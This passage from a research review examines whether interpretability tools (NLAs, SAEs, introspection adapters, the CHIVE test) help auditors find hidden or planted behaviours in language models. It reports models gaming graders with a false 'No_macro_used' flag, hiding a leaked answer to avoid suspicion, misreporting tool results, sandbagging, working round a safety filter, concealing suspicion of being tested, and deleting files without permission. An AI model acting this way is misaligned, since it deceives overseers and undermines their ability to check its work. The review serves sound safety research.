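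A short final stage of training reduced invented details. In this stage, a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Applying the same rewards and penalties throughout training made the NLA's descriptions vague.

In their results, Qwen was nearly always better at naming a writer's native language, age group or historical period from NLA descriptions than from the writing itself. So the descriptions brought out knowledge that Qwen had but couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor can therefore learn about the writer by giving the text to a stronger model, but she needs the NLA to learn what the weaker model had picked up.

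### NLAs and the hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the Haiku model from the 2025 game. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general data that left out the invented Oxford documents, and gave both tools to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some set-ups the agent could also search the Haiku model's training data. To win, the agent had to find the root cause, which was that the Haiku model had learned about flaws in reward models and was exploiting them.

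Agents with an NLA could win without access to the training data. In a typical winning run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate where it didn't belong, and ran the NLA on the answer. The NLA's output included descriptions of the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any set-up. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

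NLAs helped the agents with diagnosis but did not significantly raise the number of odd habits the agents found. The agents could already find those habits by talking to the model.

Sometimes a simple search was enough. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, they often typed something like "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The NLA added nothing there, and the researchers thought it was almost a distraction. These agents even did better than agents that also had the later training data, because those agents assumed the fault came from the later stage and spent most of their time looking there.

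This is the best result for a white-box tool in any of these games, because the tool supplied something that neither chat nor an SAE did, but some of the conditions were favourable. Earlier research had shown which layer of this model responds to reward-model bias, and the researchers trained the NLA at that layer. An NLA from a later layer described individual biases but never mentioned reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use. The NLA also began as a copy of the faulty model, so it had already learned the content of the Oxford documents, and its training may have taught it to reveal that content. That would be just as useful in practice, but the NLA's output would not be a neutral record of the activation.

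The researchers also changed the scoring. They thought the earlier rubric gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. That seems fair, but it helps a tool that produces such evidence. All of these results also come from a single model.

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical for an auditor to cover a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

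### Training a model to report on itself

Another approach uses a model's weights without anyone having to read its activations. Shenoy and colleagues made hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known planted behaviour. They then trained one small add-on, called an introspection adapter, to make any copy it was attached to describe its own behaviour. An auditor attaches the adapter to a new copy and asks the copy to describe how it behaves.

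On AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These figures date from April 2026 and seem to come from the models before the correction, so they can't be compared directly with the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion.

With the adapter, the replicated hidden-objective model admitted to 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never said that it was trying to score well with a reward model. The adapter was good for detection, whereas the NLA was good for diagnosis, although the two studies used different versions of the model. On the sandbagging models that had defeated the human team, the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for models that weren't sandbagging, so it gives some warning but also many false alarms.

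An adapter can also fail without any sign of failure. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested the method on seven hidden behaviours. Its success ranged from near-perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the researchers had trained it into the model. Where the method failed completely, it described wrong behaviours more than 95% of the time instead of reporting nothing, and these reports read as well as the correct ones.

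### Faults in readable models

All the language models in these games were opaque, and the experimenters planted the faults by ordinary training, so the games test tools for reading a model's internals. No experimenter put a fault inside a legible intervention, such as a reward model's weight on "helpfulness" or a steered feature with a misleading label, and then compared auditors who could see the named parts with auditors who couldn't.

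Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, come closer in one respect, because some of their models were readable. They trained four types of model to predict how stroke patients would fare. Two types are readable: logistic regression, which is a weighted sum, and a kind of model that can be drawn as a set of curves. The other two, boosted trees and a neural network, are opaque. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies predicted too little risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. Eight clean models served as controls.

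The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could submit invented patients to the 32 models and receive predictions, but it could not see inside any of them. It still found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, whether or not the model was of a readable type. The three misses were all on one logistic regression, where the reversed risk factor had a small effect to begin with. A script the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws.

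The auditor had missed so few flaws that reading the internals could hardly have improved detection. However, the flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. When the researchers let the auditor see the weights of two neural networks without planted flaws, its description of them was barely more accurate (0.951 against 0.947, where 1 is perfect). They didn't try this on the readable models or on any flawed model.

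Unlike AuditBench, this study counted false alarms. The auditor listed an average of 10 problems for a flawed model and 17 for a clean one. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those described real but small irregularities, and 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw came first on the list. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also produced a list, so a hospital couldn't tell from the first item alone whether its model was faulty.

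## Do results on planted problems carry over to natural ones?

Success on planted problems hasn't carried over to natural ones so far. Tools like those that helped AI auditors find some planted behaviours didn't help in a large test on behaviours nobody had planted. Planted behaviours can be unusually easy to read, because the training that creates them often changes the model's activations even on unrelated text. But the natural test also used a different task, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the planting.

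### The trace that narrow training leaves

Experimenters usually plant a behaviour by narrow training, which means further training a finished model on texts about one subject. *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes a problem this caused. Slocum had planted false facts in models to make practice cases for auditors, but the models sometimes mentioned those facts in conversations only loosely related to them. When two colleagues translated the models' middle-layer activations into words, the false facts showed up even before anyone had asked a relevant question, which made the cases too easy.

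Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured the effect in 33 models with planted behaviours. They ran each model and its original version on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activation from the altered model's, then averaged the differences over all passages. If training had changed only how the model handles the subject it was trained on, this average should reveal little about that subject. But when the researchers translated it into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data, depending on the model.

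They also added the average difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. One model had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. With the difference added, its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist included a "cozy cat coffee".

An AI agent then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the answer identified roughly the right subject and 4 or more meant it gave substantial detail.

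| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| The traces only | 82% | 24% |
| The traces and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts, no traces | 39% | 1% |

This is a much larger gain than any white-box tool produced in AuditBench, but the agent had the original model to compare with. On a subset of ten models with planted false facts, the agent did about as well when it compared them with an earlier version, the raw model from before chat training.

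Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training data. If every training document is about baking, the model can predict all of them slightly better by favouring baking words from the first token, and it sees no documents on other subjects, such as tax law, where this habit would make its predictions worse. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the part of the altered model's activation that lies along the trace with the original model's value. All three models they tried then predicted the training documents less well, and two predicted ordinary web text better. The result on web text was unclear for the third, Gemma 3 1B, because replacing other directions affected its predictions about as much.

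If overfitting causes the trace, mixing in ordinary data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added up to 80,000 passages of web text. As few as 4,000 passages weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 passages, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Adding web text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace disappeared fastest.

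Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no trace, so an auditor looking for a fault that arose in such training can't count on finding a trace of it. But Cloud and Slocum point out that narrow training can be realistic. Customers of AI companies can train models on narrow data and deploy them, and a future model that schemes against its developers might represent its plans even in unrelated conversations.

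### One quirk, seven ways to plant it

How readable a planted behaviour is depends heavily on how the experimenters planted it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with three harmless quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery*. (A model organism is a model with a planted behaviour that researchers study as a stand-in for natural ones.) The quirks were a belief in eight false facts about baking cakes (such as an oven temperature of 450°F), a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any discussion of the military.

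The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways. Three added a round of training to a finished model, using example conversations, documents that embed the quirk, or pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows it. Three more also added an equal amount of ordinary data. The seventh, integrated training, comes closest to how a real fault might arise. For this, they repeated a stage of the model's original training that used about 378,000 preference pairs, and altered or added less than 2.5% of the pairs to carry the quirk. They trained 61 models in all, each with about a billion parameters, including repeats with a second model family, shuffled data and a different way of writing the examples.

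A quirk that appears more often may be easier to find, regardless of how it was trained into the model. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared at similar rates when relevant subjects came up. The rates were about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 80% for submarines, and nearly all versions were within six percentage points of the integrated one. The researchers also tested whether a language model could guess the quirk from ordinary answers on unrelated subjects. It sometimes could with the submarine models trained on documents, so they left those models out of the main results.

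Readability still varied widely. For one submarine model, trained only on example conversations, the logit lens put 68.7% of its probability on words related to the quirk, compared with 3.4% for the integrated model, although the two models mentioned submarines about equally often. The ranking of training methods varied by quirk, tool and model family, but integrated training usually produced some of the least readable models. The logit lens results for Italian food were an exception.

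The researchers also made 96 distilled models. For each one, they took a clean model from the other family and trained it on answers written by a model that already had the quirk, called the teacher. Most teachers were the trained models, and the rest simply had an instruction to show the quirk. The activation oracle's success rates on the trained models, and on those distilled from them, were:

| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified |
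|---|---|
| Trained directly, average | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated version only | 10.8% |
| Distilled, average | 16.3% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

The oracle was much worse at identifying quirks in distilled models than in their teachers, although both show the quirks about equally often. One possible explanation is that the data used to plant quirks is written in an unnatural style, which leaves a mark on the teacher. The distilled model is trained only on the teacher's ordinary-sounding answers.

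Mixing in ordinary data had a less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues had found. It made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two of the eight comparisons using the oracle, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. The two studies may disagree partly because Szablewski and colleagues held the quirk's strength constant, whereas mixing weakened the planted beliefs in the earlier study. Szablewski and colleagues also discovered afterwards that duplicates made up about 36% of one source of their ordinary data, so their mixture was less varied than intended.

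The differences between training methods don't seem to be noise, since shuffling the training data changed little. But the only test of this used the cake facts, which were hard to read in every version.

### Why SAEs dropped out of the main results

Szablewski and colleagues also tested SAEs, but only on the Gemma models, for which ready-made SAEs existed. A judge counted how many of the features strengthened by training had labels related to the quirk. Some labels will match by chance, so the researchers estimated a noise floor by applying the judge for one quirk to models with a different quirk. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, only one of 12 models exceeded the floor, with 6.2% of its features relevant against a floor of 5.7%.

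The SAE did better on prompts about the right subject. On military prompts that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine models scored above the noise floor. That could help an auditor who already suspects a problem with military topics, but the other tools were tested without such a hint. Each floor was estimated from only seven scores, and the study used one SAE on one small model, so these results don't rule out SAEs in general.

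### Damaged models

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retested 19 of the Lottery models and found that some had lost ordinary abilities. Two models with the false cake facts showed them equally often, about 71% of the time, but one answered general questions normally while the other repeated itself. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61).

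Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to. In all six of their comparisons, adding chat data made the trained model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, partly because the trained model had picked up the formatting of the added data. They prefer to blend the trained model with the original by taking a weighted average of each parameter, with weight q on the trained value and 1 − q on the original. In one example, a blend with q = 0.8 showed the planted behaviour as often as the fully trained model did. Blending also recovered much of the medical knowledge the model had lost in training.

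Wang and colleagues then planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical models and had an agent audit 163 of them. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the agent worse at finding the age bias. There was also no simple way to correct for the damage to the models' other abilities. Models with the racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias revealed less of it if they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the damage causes the difference. A tool's score on one set of planted models may therefore depend as much on how the researchers made the models as on how well the tool works.

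### A test on behaviours nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues avoided planting altogether. Their system, CHIVE (short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users and finds out by experiment what triggers it. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
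2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
3. An agent guesses at causes and tests each guess by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new answers. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep those that score at least 8 out of 10.

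In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got this range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

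Other edits ruled out rival explanations. Gemma still made the mistake 93% of the time with the rest of the script removed, so the surrounding code wasn't the cause. A comment explaining what the parameters really do reduced the rate only to 73%. With the parameters named "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, the rate was 57%.

The researchers used these experiments to test white-box tools for counterfactual simulatability. If a tool reveals that the parameter names misled Gemma, its user should predict that renaming them will help. If it wrongly points to the surrounding code, the user should predict that renaming won't matter. The researchers can check these predictions against the recorded outcome of each edit, without knowing what happened inside the model.

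Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. The gap guards against chance, since with 30 answers before an edit and 30 after, a difference of about 13 points can easily arise even if the edit does nothing. The false claims were plausible because the agent had chosen to try each edit. The researchers also removed claims with a vague cause, an edit that changed several things at once, or a result they couldn't reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

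The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation, the definition of the behaviour, how often it occurred and a description of the edit. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the comparison conditions it could also use one tool up to five times:

- The activation oracle answered a question about the activations from any stretch of the conversation.
- The NLA described the activations at up to 32 tokens per use.
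- The SAE listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with their labels.

### The tools gave no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues scored each predictor by how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, when both were picked at random. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google:

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
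|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With the activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With the NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With the SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly hurt Gemini's. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning before its answers. Allowing more or fewer uses of a tool, or more tokens per use, changed Opus's score by at most 0.012. The researchers tried to improve the instructions by hand and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising them for each tool, but neither produced any uplift. Nor did restoring all the claims they had filtered out, which brought Gemma's total to 4,433.

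Each tool changed the verdict of Opus, the predictor, on 8% to 16% of claims, usually from "this edit matters" to "it doesn't". With the NLA, accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. Reading the descriptions made Opus more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones. The NLA would therefore have looked harmful in a test of only true claims and useful in a test of only false ones.

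The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing to be edited and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. Among 479 true claims, the descriptions that the predictor selected stated the cause in only three cases (0.6%). Descriptions of every token in the conversation stated it in only 1.2% of cases, so poor selection doesn't fully explain the low rate. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction from the conversation alone raised the score by only 0.001, so nearly everything useful in them was already visible in the text.

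The NLA's descriptions led Opus to a correct prediction in one case and a wrong one in another. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't, so Opus correctly inferred that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in natural language wouldn't change the recommendation. In the second, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Opus had predicted this correctly when it had only the conversation.

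Karvonen and colleagues think an auditor has to find different things in planted and natural behaviours. After narrow training, a model's activations often contain something that isn't in the prompt, such as a secret word, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE, the cause of a natural behaviour is already in the prompt, as "max" and "min" were. The auditor needs to know which part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and she can't learn that from a description of what is active.

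The models' own explanations did no better. The researchers trained two Qwen models to explain their own odd behaviour, then gave those explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Training the models to answer yes or no about a particular edit worked better, bringing them roughly level with Opus reading the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well, so the models don't seem to have used any private knowledge of themselves. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to produce similar data for a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.

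### How much the test can show

The test's main weakness, which Karvonen and colleagues concede, is that anyone who can run the model can answer every question by making the edit. They regard CHIVE as a stand-in for cases where no such check exists, such as working out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. They take the result as a bad sign for those cases.

The predictor could read activations but not change them, because steering or patching the model would come close to running the experiment. The result therefore doesn't apply to tools that intervene, or to alignment methods built from named parts. The highest possible score is also unclear, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. There was probably some room for improvement, because on the unfiltered claims about Qwen3-8B, a copy of that model trained on earlier CHIVE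 results beat Opus by 0.015.

Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. The researchers suggest in their post on Anthropic's site that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations for a tool to find. They still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests like this one.

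One author, apparently Samuel Marks, who supervised the study, replied under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the post. He calls the test fair and says it lowered his opinion of the tools. However, he had been more hopeful about problems that behavioural tests can't easily reach. To check whether a model holds back from serious harm because it suspects a test, the obvious experiment is to make the situation more realistic, but it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. CHIVE includes only behaviours that editing the prompt can change, which favours predictors that work from the text.

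Another commenter wondered whether some of the behaviours involved too little internal processing for a tool to read. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers when that show came first and in only 4 when it came last. In its written reasoning, the model gave the show's popularity as the reason. If lists in the training data usually start with the best item, the model may have learned to favour the first one. This would explain why a tool finds little to read, but an auditor would still want to know that the show's position had decided the answer.

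### Suggesting causes or choosing between them

In CHIVE, the predictor judges whether a proposed cause is right. Defenders of white-box tools, including Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, say the tools are better suited to suggesting causes, which an auditor can then test by other means. A tool that often misleads could still be valuable for this if it occasionally suggests a cause nobody would have thought of.

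Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading language model, given a description of an odd behaviour, can nearly always name roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 guesses. Their only evidence is four published NLA cases, in which models could usually guess the cause from the description alone. If they are right, the hard part is choosing among the guesses rather than coming up with them, which the tools failed to help with.

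How much that matters depends on whether the auditor can run experiments. With randomNum, she could ask a language model for 20 possible causes and test them all cheaply, since a CHIVE investigation costs only one or two dollars. She would hardly need a white-box tool to find the causes or to test them. She can also easily suspect that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, but that is hard to check, so she needs help choosing between explanations.

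The argument is weaker when nobody has noticed anything odd yet. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations or for guessing what has been planted in a model. AuditBench tested the second use, since its agent had to guess the behaviour itself. CHIVE tested natural behaviours that another model had already spotted. The tools might have failed in CHIVE because the behaviours were natural, because the task was to judge a proposed cause, or for both reasons. Giving the predictors the same task on planted behaviours would have helped separate these explanations, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't do this.

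## Which real failures has readability helped to find?

Readability has mostly helped people explain real failures that somebody had already noticed. In the clearest exception, researchers read a model's activations and measured signs that it represented its situation as a possible test, when its answers gave no indication of this. No developer appears to have published a case in which a concept bottleneck or a readable reward model exposed an unknown fault in a product people were using.

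| Failure | What revealed it first | What people could read | What reading it helped with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian | The answers | Descriptions of activations | Diagnosis |
| Opus 4.6 misreported tool results | Automated tests | Features and descriptions of activations | Diagnosis |
| Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule and denied it | Its code showed the breach | Descriptions of activations | Diagnosis (a likely motive) |
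| Opus 4.6 suspected tests without mentioning it | Descriptions of activations, though other models had voiced such suspicions | The same descriptions | Detection |
| GPT-4o became malicious after training on bad advice or code | Test prompts | SAE features | Diagnosis, perhaps early warning |
| ChatGPT flattered its users | Users | A published rule against flattery | Nothing before release |
| Grok posted antisemitic messages | Users | Its instructions | Diagnosis and repair |
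| OpenAI models broke published rules | Disagreements between models | The rules | Detection |

### Answers in the wrong language

During training, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The problem was noticeable without any special tool, but its cause was unclear.

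Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports what researchers saw when they used a tool to turn its activations into text. The company then called the tool an activation oracle, although it wrote free descriptions as an NLA does. The description at the word "next", well before "vodka", already mentioned Russian, and the one at "sitting" suggested broken English "likely translated from Russian". An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language of the coming answer long before the switch.

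This early signal made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that someone had translated foreign training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, which would have taught the model to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues. The researchers later found training examples like this. They also changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, so "vodka", the most obvious cue, wasn't responsible.

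Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), treats the faulty examples as the cause. That is probably right, but the evidence is that a prediction matched some data. Retraining the model without those examples would have been a stronger test.

A developer might have found the problem more simply by running a language detector over the training data and listing the English prompts with non-English answers. That list would have included legitimate translation exercises, and someone would first have had to think of making it. The NLA helped by giving the researchers that idea.

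### Misreported tool results

Anthropic found the second failure through its automated behavioural audit, in which an AI agent tests a model in hundreds of scenarios. When a tool returned a surprising result, Opus 4.6 sometimes told the user that the tool had returned the expected one. In a separate review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated them for worrying behaviour. Misreported tool results were among the most common types it found. Neither the audit nor the review used the model's internals.

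In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

When the researchers first looked at the model's internals, features related to bugs and deception were active, so they investigated whether the model meant to deceive. They then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. It showed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 while processing the question, before it called the tool. That answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

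The NLA descriptions fitted this account. They did not mention deception until the model was giving the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to mislead anyone. A similar sign appeared in plain text when the researchers had the model write the user's next message, and it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

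An auditor who had stopped at the feature labels would probably have reached a more alarming conclusion. She could have tested the benign explanation without looking at the model's internals, by rigging the tool to return a wrong result on a calculation too hard for the model to do unaided. If an earlier answer causes the misreporting, the model should then report the tool's wrong result, because it would have no answer of its own to report instead. The internals suggested that the model represented its own answer as misleading, but this test wouldn't show whether it did.

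### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

In a training task, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had to write a script without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA descriptions presented this variable as a trick to mislead the grader. The model's written output contained none of that reasoning.

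A simple search of the script would have revealed the macro, and anyone who read the script would have found the false variable odd. The NLA also pointed to a likely motive, which matters because a deliberate attempt to fool a grader is more worrying than a careless label.

The independent evidence for that motive is indirect and comes from a toy experiment with Opus 4.6. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number when the system prompt was absent.

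The researchers then edited the NLA's description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. This made odd answers more common and had a larger effect than adding a random direction, so the description had captured something that influenced the answer. However, the preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. The experiment is better evidence for NLAs as a method than for the claim about the macro.

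In other cases, a model's own text revealed much of the failure. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes an earlier version of the model that had been told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. A search it wrote for another purpose was too broad and displayed the answer. The model submitted the leaked number and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone who read the transcript could see the cover-up. The features helped with the narrower question of whether the model had sought out the answer. No worrying ones were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it first saw the answer by accident.

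Two reading tools can also give different impressions of the same act. In another session, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, so the model left a place for the user to add it later. SAE features for evasion and secrecy were active, while the NLA descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic suggests that the features tracked the act of getting round a check and didn't imply that the model considered it wrong. That is plausible, but an auditor with only one of the tools might have judged the model quite differently.

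### Could someone have guessed the causes?

Karvonen and colleagues, who built the CHIVE test, asked whether anyone had needed an NLA to think of these explanations. They took four case studies from the NLA paper and described each behaviour without its cause. They then asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses, ten times each. Both models' training data ended before the NLA paper appeared, so neither could have remembered the answers. A judge recorded how high the published cause ranked:

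| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in the wrong language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreporting a tool result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme in advance | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

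The third behaviour isn't a failure. In the fourth, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer to a maths problem even though its working led to the right one. The published explanation is that the model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer. Anthropic's researchers suspected this before they used an NLA, so the tool at most supported their guess.

The first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of samples for every behaviour and both models. This seriously weakens the claim that only an NLA could have suggested these causes. The challenge is more credible because three of the four CHIVE authors helped write the NLA paper.

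The NLA was still of some use, because it gave the investigators a reason to test one guess before the others. In the language case, its descriptions turned a vague suspicion about training data into something specific enough to search for. Opus 4.5 also guessed worst in this case, scoring 6 out of 10, though with so few samples that score is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

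The researchers also knew the published causes when they wrote the descriptions. Even a careful writer might emphasise the details that turned out to matter, whereas an investigator facing a new failure doesn't know which details those are. A fairer test would use descriptions written before anyone knew the cause.

Karvonen and colleagues left out cases such as reasoning about a grader, because auditors already look for that. They think the NLA supports an existing suspicion in such cases, which fairly describes the macro case.

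### Unspoken suspicion of tests

Recent Claude models had sometimes written in their reasoning that they suspected they were being tested, which makes their good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for suspicions that Opus 4.6 didn't mention.

The NLA described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response, and a transcript counted as aware of being tested if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic puts the rate at 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

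These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If an NLA wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 1,000, the measure would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, because the researchers sample 50 tokens from each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The measure passed several checks of this kind. When they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried. When they steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing, the measure generally moved in the expected direction.

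In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, however, the tool found less awareness of being tested than the model had stated openly. The 50 tokens rarely fell near the short passage where the model said it suspected a test, and even the descriptions beside that passage didn't mention one.

A simpler method gave similar evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 4.6 before release, asked it which of two conversations was an evaluation. It was right 80% of the time, although it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of the institute's test interactions. The two earlier models in the comparison were right 62% and 72% of the time, but mentioned evaluation in about 11% of interactions. The institute could therefore see from text alone that the new model recognised tests more often than it mentioned them.

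Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA to asking the model directly. A question prompts the model to draw conclusions it may not have drawn at the time, and a deceptive model could lie. Both reasons are sound, and they make this the strongest case for reading a model's internals to detect a real problem.

To find out how much the problem mattered, Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's direction for awareness of being tested, then repeated some of the safety tests. It concluded that this awareness may modestly reduce bad behaviour, and that a much less suspicious Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse. This is the closest any published audit of a released model comes to using a named intervention to expose a problem.

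In the Mythos Preview audit, steering again had effects that the labels didn't suggest. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had it continue from just before that point. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, apparently because it deliberated less. In a session where the model was searching for passwords, strengthening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made it search less, because it stopped and refused the task.

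### Persona features in GPT-4o

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It falls between a planted fault and a natural one, because the experimenters deliberately supplied the bad training data but didn't train the model to be malicious in general.

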